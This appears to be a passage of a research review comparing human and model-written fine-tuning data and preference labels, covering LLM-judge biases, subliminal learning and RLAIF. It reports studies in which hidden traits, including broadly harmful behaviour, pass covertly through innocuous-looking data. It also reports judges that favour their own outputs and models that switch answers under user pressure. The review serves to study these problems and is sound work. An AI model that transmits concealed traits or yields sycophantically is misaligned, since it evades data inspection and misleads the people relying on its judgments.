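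Some copied habits are easy to spot. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) describe Lucie, an open French-English model, and the two assistants they made from it. Before fine-tuning, they deleted responses containing any of about 30 names, including "ChatGPT" and "Anthropic", because Lucie might otherwise have introduced itself as another company's model. They also added 480 examples about Lucie. Keyword filters can catch names and stock refusal phrases, but not a preference for long answers or a habit of accepting the user's premises.

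### Comparisons in which the prompts also changed

The two Lucie assistants allow a rough comparison of human and model data, though their fine-tuning sets also differ in size. Gouvert and colleagues fine-tuned one on 214,512 examples that they classed as human-made, and the other, v1.1, on 1,384,420 examples, 92% of them synthetic. V1.1 scored nearly 20 points higher on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, but the two were about equal on multilingual tests.

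The two versions also differed in their prompts, languages and amount of data. V1.1's data included 199,918 maths problems from Tülu 3's persona-based sets, which the human version lacked. The base model scored 23.5% on GSM8K, so v1.1 must have reached about 43%. This was more than double the score of the next best synthetic mix the team tried, so that mix scored at most 22%, no better than the human version. Model authorship therefore wasn't enough to produce the gain, and the maths problems are the likelier cause. The team also tried many synthetic mixes before choosing v1.1 but describes no such search for the human mix.

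The label "human" is imprecise here too. Machine translations of Dolly, a set of human-written prompts and answers, make up 21% of the human mix, and about half the mix comes from datasets that v1.1 also uses.

The human version could find a sentence planted in a document of up to 32,000 tokens, but v1.1, whose responses came mostly from models, reached only 22,000. Synthetic data probably didn't cause the gap, because an earlier Lucie assistant was also trained mostly on model-written responses and reached 32,000. That assistant had about a quarter as much fine-tuning data as v1.1, which fits the explanation Gouvert and colleagues prefer, that v1.1 had too much training on short sequences.

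In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) did equalise the number of examples, fine-tuning Llama 2, now an old model, on 10,000 from each of four datasets. They repeated this with three random samples and averaged the results. The prompts again differed between datasets. The scores below measure how much wording the model's answers share with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

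| Fine-tuning data | Written by | Score on FLAN 2021 (structured tasks) | Score on Instructions in the Wild (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | People | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Models | 0.121 | 0.191 |
| Self-Instruct | Models | 0.051 | 0.069 |

Das and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that both human datasets beat both synthetic ones. Cleaned Alpaca, which is synthetic, is ahead of the human-written Super-Natural Instructions on both tests, and on the open-ended test it is far ahead of everything else. On FLAN 2021, the best human dataset leads the best synthetic one by 0.018, while the two human datasets differ by 0.058 and the two synthetic ones by 0.070. The particular dataset a model was trained on predicts its score much better than whether people wrote the data.

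In another part of the same study, the team kept the prompts fixed and made half of the answers in a dataset wrong, for example by changing "True" to "False". Llama 2 did worse after training on the corrupted version of Super-Natural Instructions than on the original, so wrong answers alone can hurt performance.

Varied prompts may make up for that harm. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, had a GPT-3 model write tasks, inputs and answers, starting from only 15 human examples. When they checked 200 of the results, 56.5% were fully correct, and 21.5% had a wrong answer. They then trained one model on this dataset and another on Super-Natural Instructions, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the synthetic data scored 18 points higher on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 16 points higher on LMentry, a set of simple language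 tasks. They think the data is especially useful for tasks unlike those in classic language-processing datasets. If so, the gains come largely from the prompts. This is an old result, and the answers came from a model much weaker than today's teachers.

### Comparisons on the same prompts

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) comes much closer to isolating the effect of who or what wrote the responses. The researchers took questions that already had human-written answers, collected new answers from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and fine-tuned student models on each set of answers. Students trained on the answers from these models consistently outperformed those trained on the human answers.

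The researchers attribute the advantage of model-written answers to familiarity. Both students they examined, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat, had much lower perplexity on the model-written answers than on the human ones. But these students were already chat assistants, so their earlier training may have made assistant-like prose familiar. A base model might benefit less from model-written answers. Those answers could also have included more of the reasoning, which would help a student whether or not the style was familiar.

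Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a student model may assign high perplexity to an answer whose content it could have produced in different words. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes a corrected measure for choosing between ways of generating answers. The problem seems especially likely with human answers, since people vary their wording more than models do.

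A larger experiment compared different teacher models but included no human-written answers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts, then fine-tuned five small base models on each set of answers. On two benchmarks, a GPT-4 judge then compared each student's answers with a reference model's. Bigger teachers were often worse. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the 27B version for almost all of the students, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was better than the 405B version.

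Xu and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, since a large model's answers can be too advanced for the student. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before fine-tuning. Combining this loss with a quality score from a reward model predicted the best teacher better than almost all the alternatives they tried. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own model family. The base model Gemma-2-2B learned best from Gemma-2-2b-it, the assistant Google made from it, even though much stronger teachers were available.

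The differences between teachers were large. A 4B Llama student trained on answers to a second set of 100,000 prompts scored an average of 16.2 when the answers came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 14.9 when they came from Gemma-2-9b-it and 5.7 when they came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers taught the student to write short answers, which the judge scored lower. Length can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is just as wide on the one measure that corrects for length (19.2 for Qwen against 6.6 for GPT-4).

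In their other results, the choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice between one teacher's answers, and more than the choice of prompts. They had Gemma-2-9b-it write five answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best or the worst. The 4B student scored 13.9 with the best answers and 12.0 with the worst. With the same teacher, the same student scored 13.6 when trained on the main set of prompts and 14.9 when trained on the second set, which mixes human-written and synthetic prompts. Both sets were large and varied, so this comparison is weak evidence about what would happen with narrow or repetitive prompts.

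The reverse experiment keeps the response source the same and changes who wrote the prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* compares its human-written prompts with the model-written prompts in Magpie-Ultra. Both training sets had 49,052 examples, with responses from the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.20 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, after training on the set with human prompts, and 5.61 after training on the set with synthetic ones.

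The researchers attribute the gap solely to the instructions, but some of the 0.59-point difference may come from how they selected examples. To match the size of Magpie-Ultra, they kept only the examples that a language model had rated highest from roughly 400,000 of their own. The gap was 0.14 points when they compared 300,000 examples with another Magpie dataset, which required much less selection. A random sample would have been a fairer way to match the sizes.

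Removing the human-written sources from a published mixture like Tülu 3's would be a weak test of how human authorship affects the model. The responses known to be written by people are such a small share of the SFT data that deleting them would probably change most scores by less than the noise between training runs. Their prompts would be deleted too, so a mixture missing the same number of model-written chat records would be a better control than the full mixture.

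### Evaluators that prefer model-written text

All of these comparisons depend on how the researchers scored the students. If the evaluator favors the style of model-written text, a student that has copied this style will score higher without being more helpful.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the *HREF* benchmark from instructions with human-written answers. While building it, they asked four language models to choose between a model's response and the human one, and all four strongly preferred the model's. This doesn't prove the four models were biased, because the model responses might have been better, and the team didn't ask people to make the same choice.

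The result is worrying because these judges did well on an ordinary check. On pairs of model responses, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agreed with the majority of human annotators 66.2% of the time, about as often as another annotator did (67.0%). Showing the judge a human-written answer for reference raised its agreement to 67.9%. But both responses in each pair came from models, so a general preference for model style would have cancelled out, and a judge with that preference could pass the check while still underrating a student that writes like a person.

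Metrics that measure similarity to a reference answer have their own bias. Lyu and colleagues found that two such metrics agreed better with human annotators when the reference came from GPT-4-Turbo than when it came from a person. They attribute this to model-written texts resembling one another in syntax and style. Das and colleagues' comparison uses such metrics, so its scores partly reflect whose style the reference answers resembled.

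The HREF leaderboard shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. It scores open questions by similarity to a human answer, and brainstorming with a Llama judge that uses no human reference. After SFT alone, the 70B version of Tülu 3 beat the benchmark's reference model on 95.1% of open questions, the best result of all 37 models, but on only 2.8% of brainstorming tasks. After DPO, it scored 56.9% and 51.3%. DPO would therefore appear to make the model much worse if judged only on open questions, and much better if judged only on brainstorming. The scoring methods don't fully explain this difference, because the two tasks call for different kinds of answer, but a comparison of human and model data could easily reverse in the same way.

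Laurito, Davis and colleagues added the missing human judgments in *AI AI Bias* (2024). They gave GPT-4 two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and asked which product to buy. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time. Human raters, who didn't know who had written what, chose that description 28% of the time. For abstracts of scientific papers, GPT-4 chose the GPT-4 version 77% of the time and human raters chose it 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call this result inconclusive, since GPT-4 may write better abstracts than researchers.

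The human raters were research assistants, and they made only a few hundred choices. Quality still doesn't easily explain the product result, because GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about which description was better. The true preference may be stronger than 88%, because GPT-4 picked the first product in about 75% of its choices. The team showed each pair in both orders, so this position bias pulls the measured preference towards 50%.

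Judges may also favour students trained on data from related models, as *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model on the judge's data, then used that model's answers to train a new student. The judge's bias towards the new student averaged 19.3% on the paper's measure, even though the student was never trained directly on the judge's answers. When the judge and the teacher were different models from the same series, the bias averaged 8.9%.

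Such bias would make a comparison between human answers and GPT-4o's answers misleading if GPT-4o were the judge. But it can't explain why models fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses ranked last in the study by Xu and colleagues, because the judges there were GPT-4 models. If anything, the bias may have made the fine-tuned models' results look better than they were.

Human raters who don't know which data each student was trained on would avoid the problem, as would tasks with answers that a program can check. Where neither is practical, researchers can at least report the results of several judges from different model families.

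### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the writer's influence has been visible in the text, at least in principle. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which it isn't, and called it subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out clearly:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction, such as to love cats.
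2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on what is left, without the hidden instruction, and ask for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that, in the original work, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with negative associations.

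The usual control is a student trained on numbers from the same model without the hidden instruction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses this design for three model families. The design is a very clean test of the response source, because the prompt type, format and visible content are the same and only the teacher's hidden trait differs.

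Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by shared initialization, meaning that the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student start at $\theta_0$ and the teacher be at $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

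$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta^\top \Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore either moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move at all, whether the prompt concerns owls or numbers. If the student had started from a different point, the difference in outputs would also reflect every other difference between the two models, and the step might not lead towards the trait. The argument applies most directly to a teacher that acquired its trait by fine-tuning. For a teacher with a hidden instruction, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

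Several experiments support the condition that teacher and student share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that was fine-tuned to count letters and then answered 11,000 general instructions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on these answers. A control student, trained with the same prompts and seed but on the original model's answers, stayed at 26.6% accuracy. A Nemotron student, from a different base model, scored 9.5%, about the same as its own control's 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

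Newer results suggest that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share an initialization, though sharing one seems to make the effect much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer even between base models that differ in starting weights, pretraining data, size and architecture, though it can work better in one direction than in the other. Ordinary text may also carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do, but it is harder to be sure that such text contains no hint of the trait.

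How much this matters for real assistants is unclear. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A Qwen student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. The trait also depended on context: when they replaced Qwen's default system prompt with one for ChatGPT at test time, the rank-32 student named wolves only 19.9% of the time. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports that the effect doesn't require LoRA. Its experiments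 use base models rather than chat assistants, which may explain the disagreement.

If the effect occurs in ordinary fine-tuning, reading the data won't reveal everything that a student takes from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, but the paraphraser may add a signal of its own. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* reports that a teacher's preferences can pass to a student through the teacher's faithful paraphrases of other people's sentences. Its tests include a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrasing sentences that insult dolphins. A human answer that a model has polished may therefore carry some of the model's traits along with the person's content.

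A student may not pick up exactly the trait its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, and measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 rose. In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of naming "green" more than that of naming "emerald". Similar patterns appeared when the data consisted of maths solutions or Python code, both common in open SFT mixtures. Zhao and Zhong used only students that started from the same checkpoint as their teacher, and a favourite colour is a much simpler trait than a habit of hedging or flattery. But if those habits spread in the same way, a test for the teacher's exact habit could miss a related one in the student.

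## Human and AI preference labels on the same responses

Preference labels allow a closer comparison of people and models than written responses do, because a person and a model can judge the same two responses to the same prompt. If assistants trained on the two sets of labels then differ, the prompts and responses can't be the cause. The difference could still come from the instructions, because the guidelines for human annotators rarely have the same text as the model's scoring prompt.

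Labels from two sources can disagree because one set contains more careless errors or because the two sets reflect different preferences. These causes have very different effects on training.

### Random errors and systematic bias

Suppose an annotator would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, but records the wrong choice at random at rate $e$. The label then favours A with probability

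$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If 88% of correct labels prefer response A and one label in ten is flipped at random, about 80% of the observed labels prefer A. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of correct labels prefer A and labels are flipped at rate $e$, the observed fraction $p'$ satisfies $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. Random errors therefore narrow A's lead but don't reverse it as long as $e$ is below one half. Detecting the narrower lead takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 6.3 times as many at 30%.

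Extra labels don't help against a systematic bias. In the formula for reward models, which Liu and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. A bias towards some feature, such as a confident tone, adds a constant $b$ when A has the feature and B lacks it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta q + b)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is how much better A is in other respects. If the responses are equally good and $b = 0.5$, A wins about 62% of the time. Collecting more labels reduces the standard error of the measured rate from about 5 points with 100 labels to about half a point with 10,000, but the rate converges to 62% rather than 50%. A bias can also reverse the order of two responses. If A is worse by 0.3, it still wins 55% of the time, so a reward model fitted to these labels will score the worse response higher.

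The distinction is less clear when annotators make more errors on some kinds of pair than on others. Suppose correctness adds 1.0 to the log-odds that annotators prefer a response, and a confident tone adds 0.5, so they would prefer a hesitant correct answer to a confident wrong one. If they have no time to check facts, they might flip 30% of the labels on pairs that differ only in correctness, and none on pairs that differ only in tone. Correct answers would then win 59% of the time instead of 73%, and a reward model trained on both kinds of pair would assign correctness a value of only 0.37. It would therefore score the confident wrong answer higher, even though the annotators themselves prefer the correct one.

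*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias more broadly, counting an AI judge as biased whenever its preference probabilities differ from people's. Under this definition, random label flips are bias, and so is checking facts more carefully than people do. The definition makes sense for predicting what people would choose, but less sense for building an assistant that makes fewer mistakes.

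### Mixing labels from two sources

If a share $w$ of the labels comes from a model and the rest from people, and both sources label the same kinds of pair, the mixed labels favour A with probability

$$(1-w)\,\sigma(\Delta q + b_H) + w\,\sigma(\Delta q + b_M)$$

where $b_H$ is the human bias and $b_M$ the model's. Let people favour confident answers with $b_H = 0.5$ and the model favour cautious ones equally strongly, with $b_M = -0.5$. Between equally good responses, the confident one wins 62% of human labels and 38% of model labels. In an even mixture it wins 50%, and the two biases cancel. With 20% model labels it wins 57%, and with 80% it wins 43%.

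A developer who raises the model's share of labels to save money can therefore turn a confident assistant into a cautious one, even though the humans and the model each judge responses as they did before. The share at which the biases cancel also depends on their strength. If the model's bias were twice as strong, at $-1$, only 35% model labels would balance the human ones, and an even mixture would favour caution.

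Whether the biases cancel also depends on which prompts each source labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, people labelled helpfulness and a model labelled harmlessness. When each source labels its own kind of prompt, a reward model can learn one source's bias for ordinary questions and the other's for risky ones. The assistant would then behave quite differently from one trained on the same proportions of human and model labels in a mixture where the biases cancel.

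If human and AI labels are biased in the same direction, mixing them doesn't cancel the bias, whatever the proportions. Keeping only the pairs on which both sources agree doesn't remove it either. Suppose both favour response A with $b = 0.5$ and judge independently, so that each chooses A in 62% of equally good pairs. Both choose A in 39% of these pairs and both choose B in 14%, so A wins 73% of the pairs that remain. The filter amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, so the bias doesn't grow relative to quality, but the labels look more reliable than they are.

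*DIAL* (2026) describes a method for combining human and AI preference labels without fixing the share of each in advance. It first removes the AI judge's bias toward the response shown first or second, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to decide how much to rely on the judge. It gives more weight to the human data when the judge's preferences predict people's preferences poorly.

The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI judgments in a single label. For each new pair, it retrieves similar pairs that people have already labelled and shows them as examples to several language models, whose combined judgment becomes the label. It merges the models' judgments to reduce any one model's bias, but this can't remove a bias they all share.

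### RLAIF against RLHF

The best-known direct comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023. Lee, Phatale and colleagues had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model of the time, label the response pairs in existing human preference datasets. They trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning.

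They did this for summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summaries and helpful dialogue, human raters ranked the results without knowing which labels each came from. For harmless dialogue, the raters marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe.

| Task and measure | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
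| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: SFT responses rated harmless | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLHF responses rated harmless | 76% | 78% |
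| Harmless dialogue: RLAIF responses rated harmless | 88% | 91% |

The raters had no significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF for summaries or helpful dialogue. Much of the advantage that both methods had over SFT in summaries came from length, since they produced summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model.

The human-label and AI-label setups differed in more than the source of the labels. The AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% to 40%, while each human label only recorded which response was preferred. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints. The team relied partly on a language model's judgments to choose the final version of each assistant, which could have pushed both versions towards responses that language models rate highly.

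The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices on held-out pairs less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue. The final assistants were still about equally good, which is consistent with many of the AI labels' errors being random. It could also mean, as Lee and colleagues suggest, that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness.

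Results with a much weaker judge give more support to the first explanation. Labels from PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the model being trained, matched human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Raters still preferred the model trained with the XS labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, which is not significantly less than the 71% for the model trained with the L labels.

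PaLM 2 XS also had a strong position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position again for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. To cancel this bias, they showed the model every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that the bias favored each summary once. This method doesn't work for a preference for cautious or flattering responses, because the researchers can't reverse that preference at will.

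The label source made a clear difference only on the harmless dialogue task. PaLM 2 L may have judged harm more consistently than the human annotators did, or it may have been biased towards caution. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations, because an assistant that declined every request would presumably score close to 100%.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. Raters preferred the resulting assistant to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the assistant trained on human labels alone, but the difference wasn't significant. Raters had no preference between the two assistants when comparing them directly. The experiment tested only one mixture, on a task where PaLM 2 L agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (73 to 77%), so there may have been little bias to cancel. They suggest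 that using far more AI labels than human labels might work better, since they estimated AI labels to be more than ten times cheaper.

The choice of dataset could matter more than the choice of judge. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and found that neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT model after correcting for length.

### What human and model judges like

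People and models can produce similar win rates while preferring different things, because a rater's overall choice combines many qualities. In 2024, researchers tried to separate these qualities in about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on 29 properties. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each property raised a response's chance of winning, separately for Arena users' votes and GPT-4-Turbo's own choices.

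With everything else equal, users preferred the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo preferred it 76% of the time. For moderate errors the figures were 52% and 58%, and for minor errors both were close to 50%. Users also disliked responses in which the model admitted its limits, especially when the request was unsafe, and preferred responses that supported their opinions. They gave little weight to whether a response corrected their mistakes, while GPT-4-Turbo favoured such corrections and gave more weight to harmlessness.

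The gap on errors is probably smaller than it looks. GPT-4-Turbo both judged the responses and identified their errors, so the analysis counted only the errors it detected. Users could also share its preferences but apply them less reliably. If they flipped a quarter of their labels at random, a 76% preference would fall to 63%, which is the figure for users. Users' dislike of admitted limits is harder to explain this way, because random flips pull every preference towards 50% and can't create a dislike that wasn't there.

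Arena users also judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. A user who has just stated an opinion has a personal reason to prefer answers that agree with it, which GPT-4-Turbo and hired annotators reading someone else's prompt lack. This preference for agreement may therefore be specific to people judging their own conversations, and human labels collected in another way might show less of it.

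The 2024 analysis could find differences only in properties listed in advance. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used a method that doesn't need such a list. They combined 27,734 human-labeled pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so the results concern taste and values rather than factual accuracy.

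The researchers used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, represented each difference using a few of 32 features. GPT-5.1 then read the pairs with the strongest values of each feature and described what they had in common. Another model checked each description on 100 further pairs, and 18 features passed. For each of these, the researchers estimated how much it changed a response's chance of being preferred, correcting for length.

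The models agreed with human labels on 68 to 71% of pairs and with each other on about 82%. Random error could produce the same figures even if the models shared no tastes that people lack. Suppose every pair has a better response, each model picks it 90% of the time, people pick it 75% of the time, and all errors are independent. Two models would then agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of pairs, and a model and a person on $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$.

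The separate features are more informative, because random errors can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. All three models favoured responses that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge to disfavour responses that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI. These reversals are differences in taste, unless they are due to chance in the sample.

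Other differences are less clear. Both people and models preferred responses that dealt with emotions and empathy to those that framed a situation as a chance for personal growth, but people's preference was at least seven points weaker. Noisier human labels could explain this gap. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored responses that fulfilled requests for harmful or inappropriate content about six points less than people did.

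These features describe only a small part of what the judges respond to. Using all 32, the researchers could predict a judge's choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that also used the judges' choices to find features reached 0.81 to 0.84, but people could interpret very few of those features. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61% of the time, even though the researchers randomised the order.

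Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 10,418 pairs from two Reddit forums, one on academia and one on law. It agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of them. Random choice would give 50% agreement, so GPT-5.1 must have systematically chosen what users rejected. In the academic forum, it favoured longer and more formal comments than users did. In the legal forum, it favoured advice to file lawsuits or install cameras less than users did. Users there also rated automated replies that pointed to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them.

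Forum ratings may reflect a reply's visibility or humor as well as the quality of its advice, so the 30% agreement doesn't measure how far GPT-5.1 departs from human judgment in general. Comparisons of human and model labels depend heavily on the dataset. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 70% of pairs in one collection and 30% in another, and the collections differed in their prompts, their responses, the people involved and how they expressed a preference.

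### Labels from a very small model

A weak judge may still be useful. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used judges with 125 million or 500 million parameters. They trained each judge on the human labels for 30% of a dataset and had it label the other 70%. They then ran DPO on that 70% with either the original human labels or the judge's labels, so the prompts and responses were the same in both cases.

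In their own method, each pair also gets a weight according to the judge's confidence:

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the judge's scores for the response it prefers and the one it rejects. If the judge gives its choice an 88% chance of being right, the pair has a weight of 0.76. At 62%, the weight is only 0.24. Near-ties therefore have little influence on training.

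The table shows results for HH-RLHF, averaged over four sizes of student model. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the student's response higher than an SFT model's.

| Students | Original human labels | Small model's labels, earlier method | Small model's labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B to 13B | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |

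A further test used human labels for the whole dataset, which gave them an advantage. The weighted labels still did better on HH-RLHF with a 7B Qwen student (75.2% against 72.7%), but the human labels did better with a 1.3B OPT student (71.9% against 69.9%). All these figures come from single training runs, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

A small judge might improve on its training labels partly because it learns from tens of thousands of them. If individual annotators make random errors, the judge's predictions will partly average them out. But it would copy a bias shared by the annotators, because that bias would look like any other pattern in the labels. The judge's labels are best understood as generalised human labels, and the experiment provides little evidence about judges whose preferences come from other sources.

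Averaging can't easily explain the middle column. With the earlier method, the small judges agreed with the human labels on only 52 to 53% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 63 to 64% for the newer judges. If labels with 52% agreement were human labels with random errors, only about 4% of the original lead of one response over the other would remain. Yet students trained on the earlier method's labels scored as well as students trained on the human labels. Perhaps much of the gain doesn't depend on the labels, and training a student on random labels would show how much.

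The scoring is also a weak point, because no person judged the students' responses. For HH-RLHF, the reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored them, and it was trained partly on labels written by language models. It may well have given higher scores to the students trained on model labels for reasons that people wouldn't share. The students also started from different points, because Afzali and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on the responses that its own label source preferred. If they measured each student against its own starting point, a poor start would have made later progress look larger.

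*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares cheap preference labels with original and random ones on HH-RLHF. The cheap labels come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With DPO, the probe's labels did worse than 50,000 original labels but clearly better than random ones. With IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, the probe's labels did better than both. A small human evaluation agreed with the automated one on the direction of all six comparisons. Cheap labels can therefore be informative, but whether they match human labels depends on the training method.

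### How stable the judgments are

These comparisons all treat the human labels as a record of what people prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology called choice blindness to test how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. On four trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

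The workers noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. In 21% of cases, the worker's explanation drew on the rejected response as if they had preferred it. In 35%, it drew on the response they had actually chosen, although they hadn't reported a swap. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either response.

The swaps show that people often can't remember or defend a choice a few seconds later. The label is already recorded by then, so what matters for training is whether people would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, and the swaps don't show that. The workers also saw only one response on the explanation page, while some annotation tools keep both in view. The workers agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is a more direct sign that labels are unstable.

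Wu gave fifteen language models a similar test on 200 HH-RLHF pairs. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, the next message stated matter-of-factly that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33%. These figures aren't comparable with the human ones, because the models could still read their own earlier answers. When Wu had the models give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the rates of three other models also rose significantly.

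Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the next message described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other response was much better, the median model switched to that response 91.4% of the time. Ordinary labelling doesn't include such a message, but annotation instructions that hint at what the researcher expects could apply similar pressure. Two teams using the same judge might then collect quite different labels.

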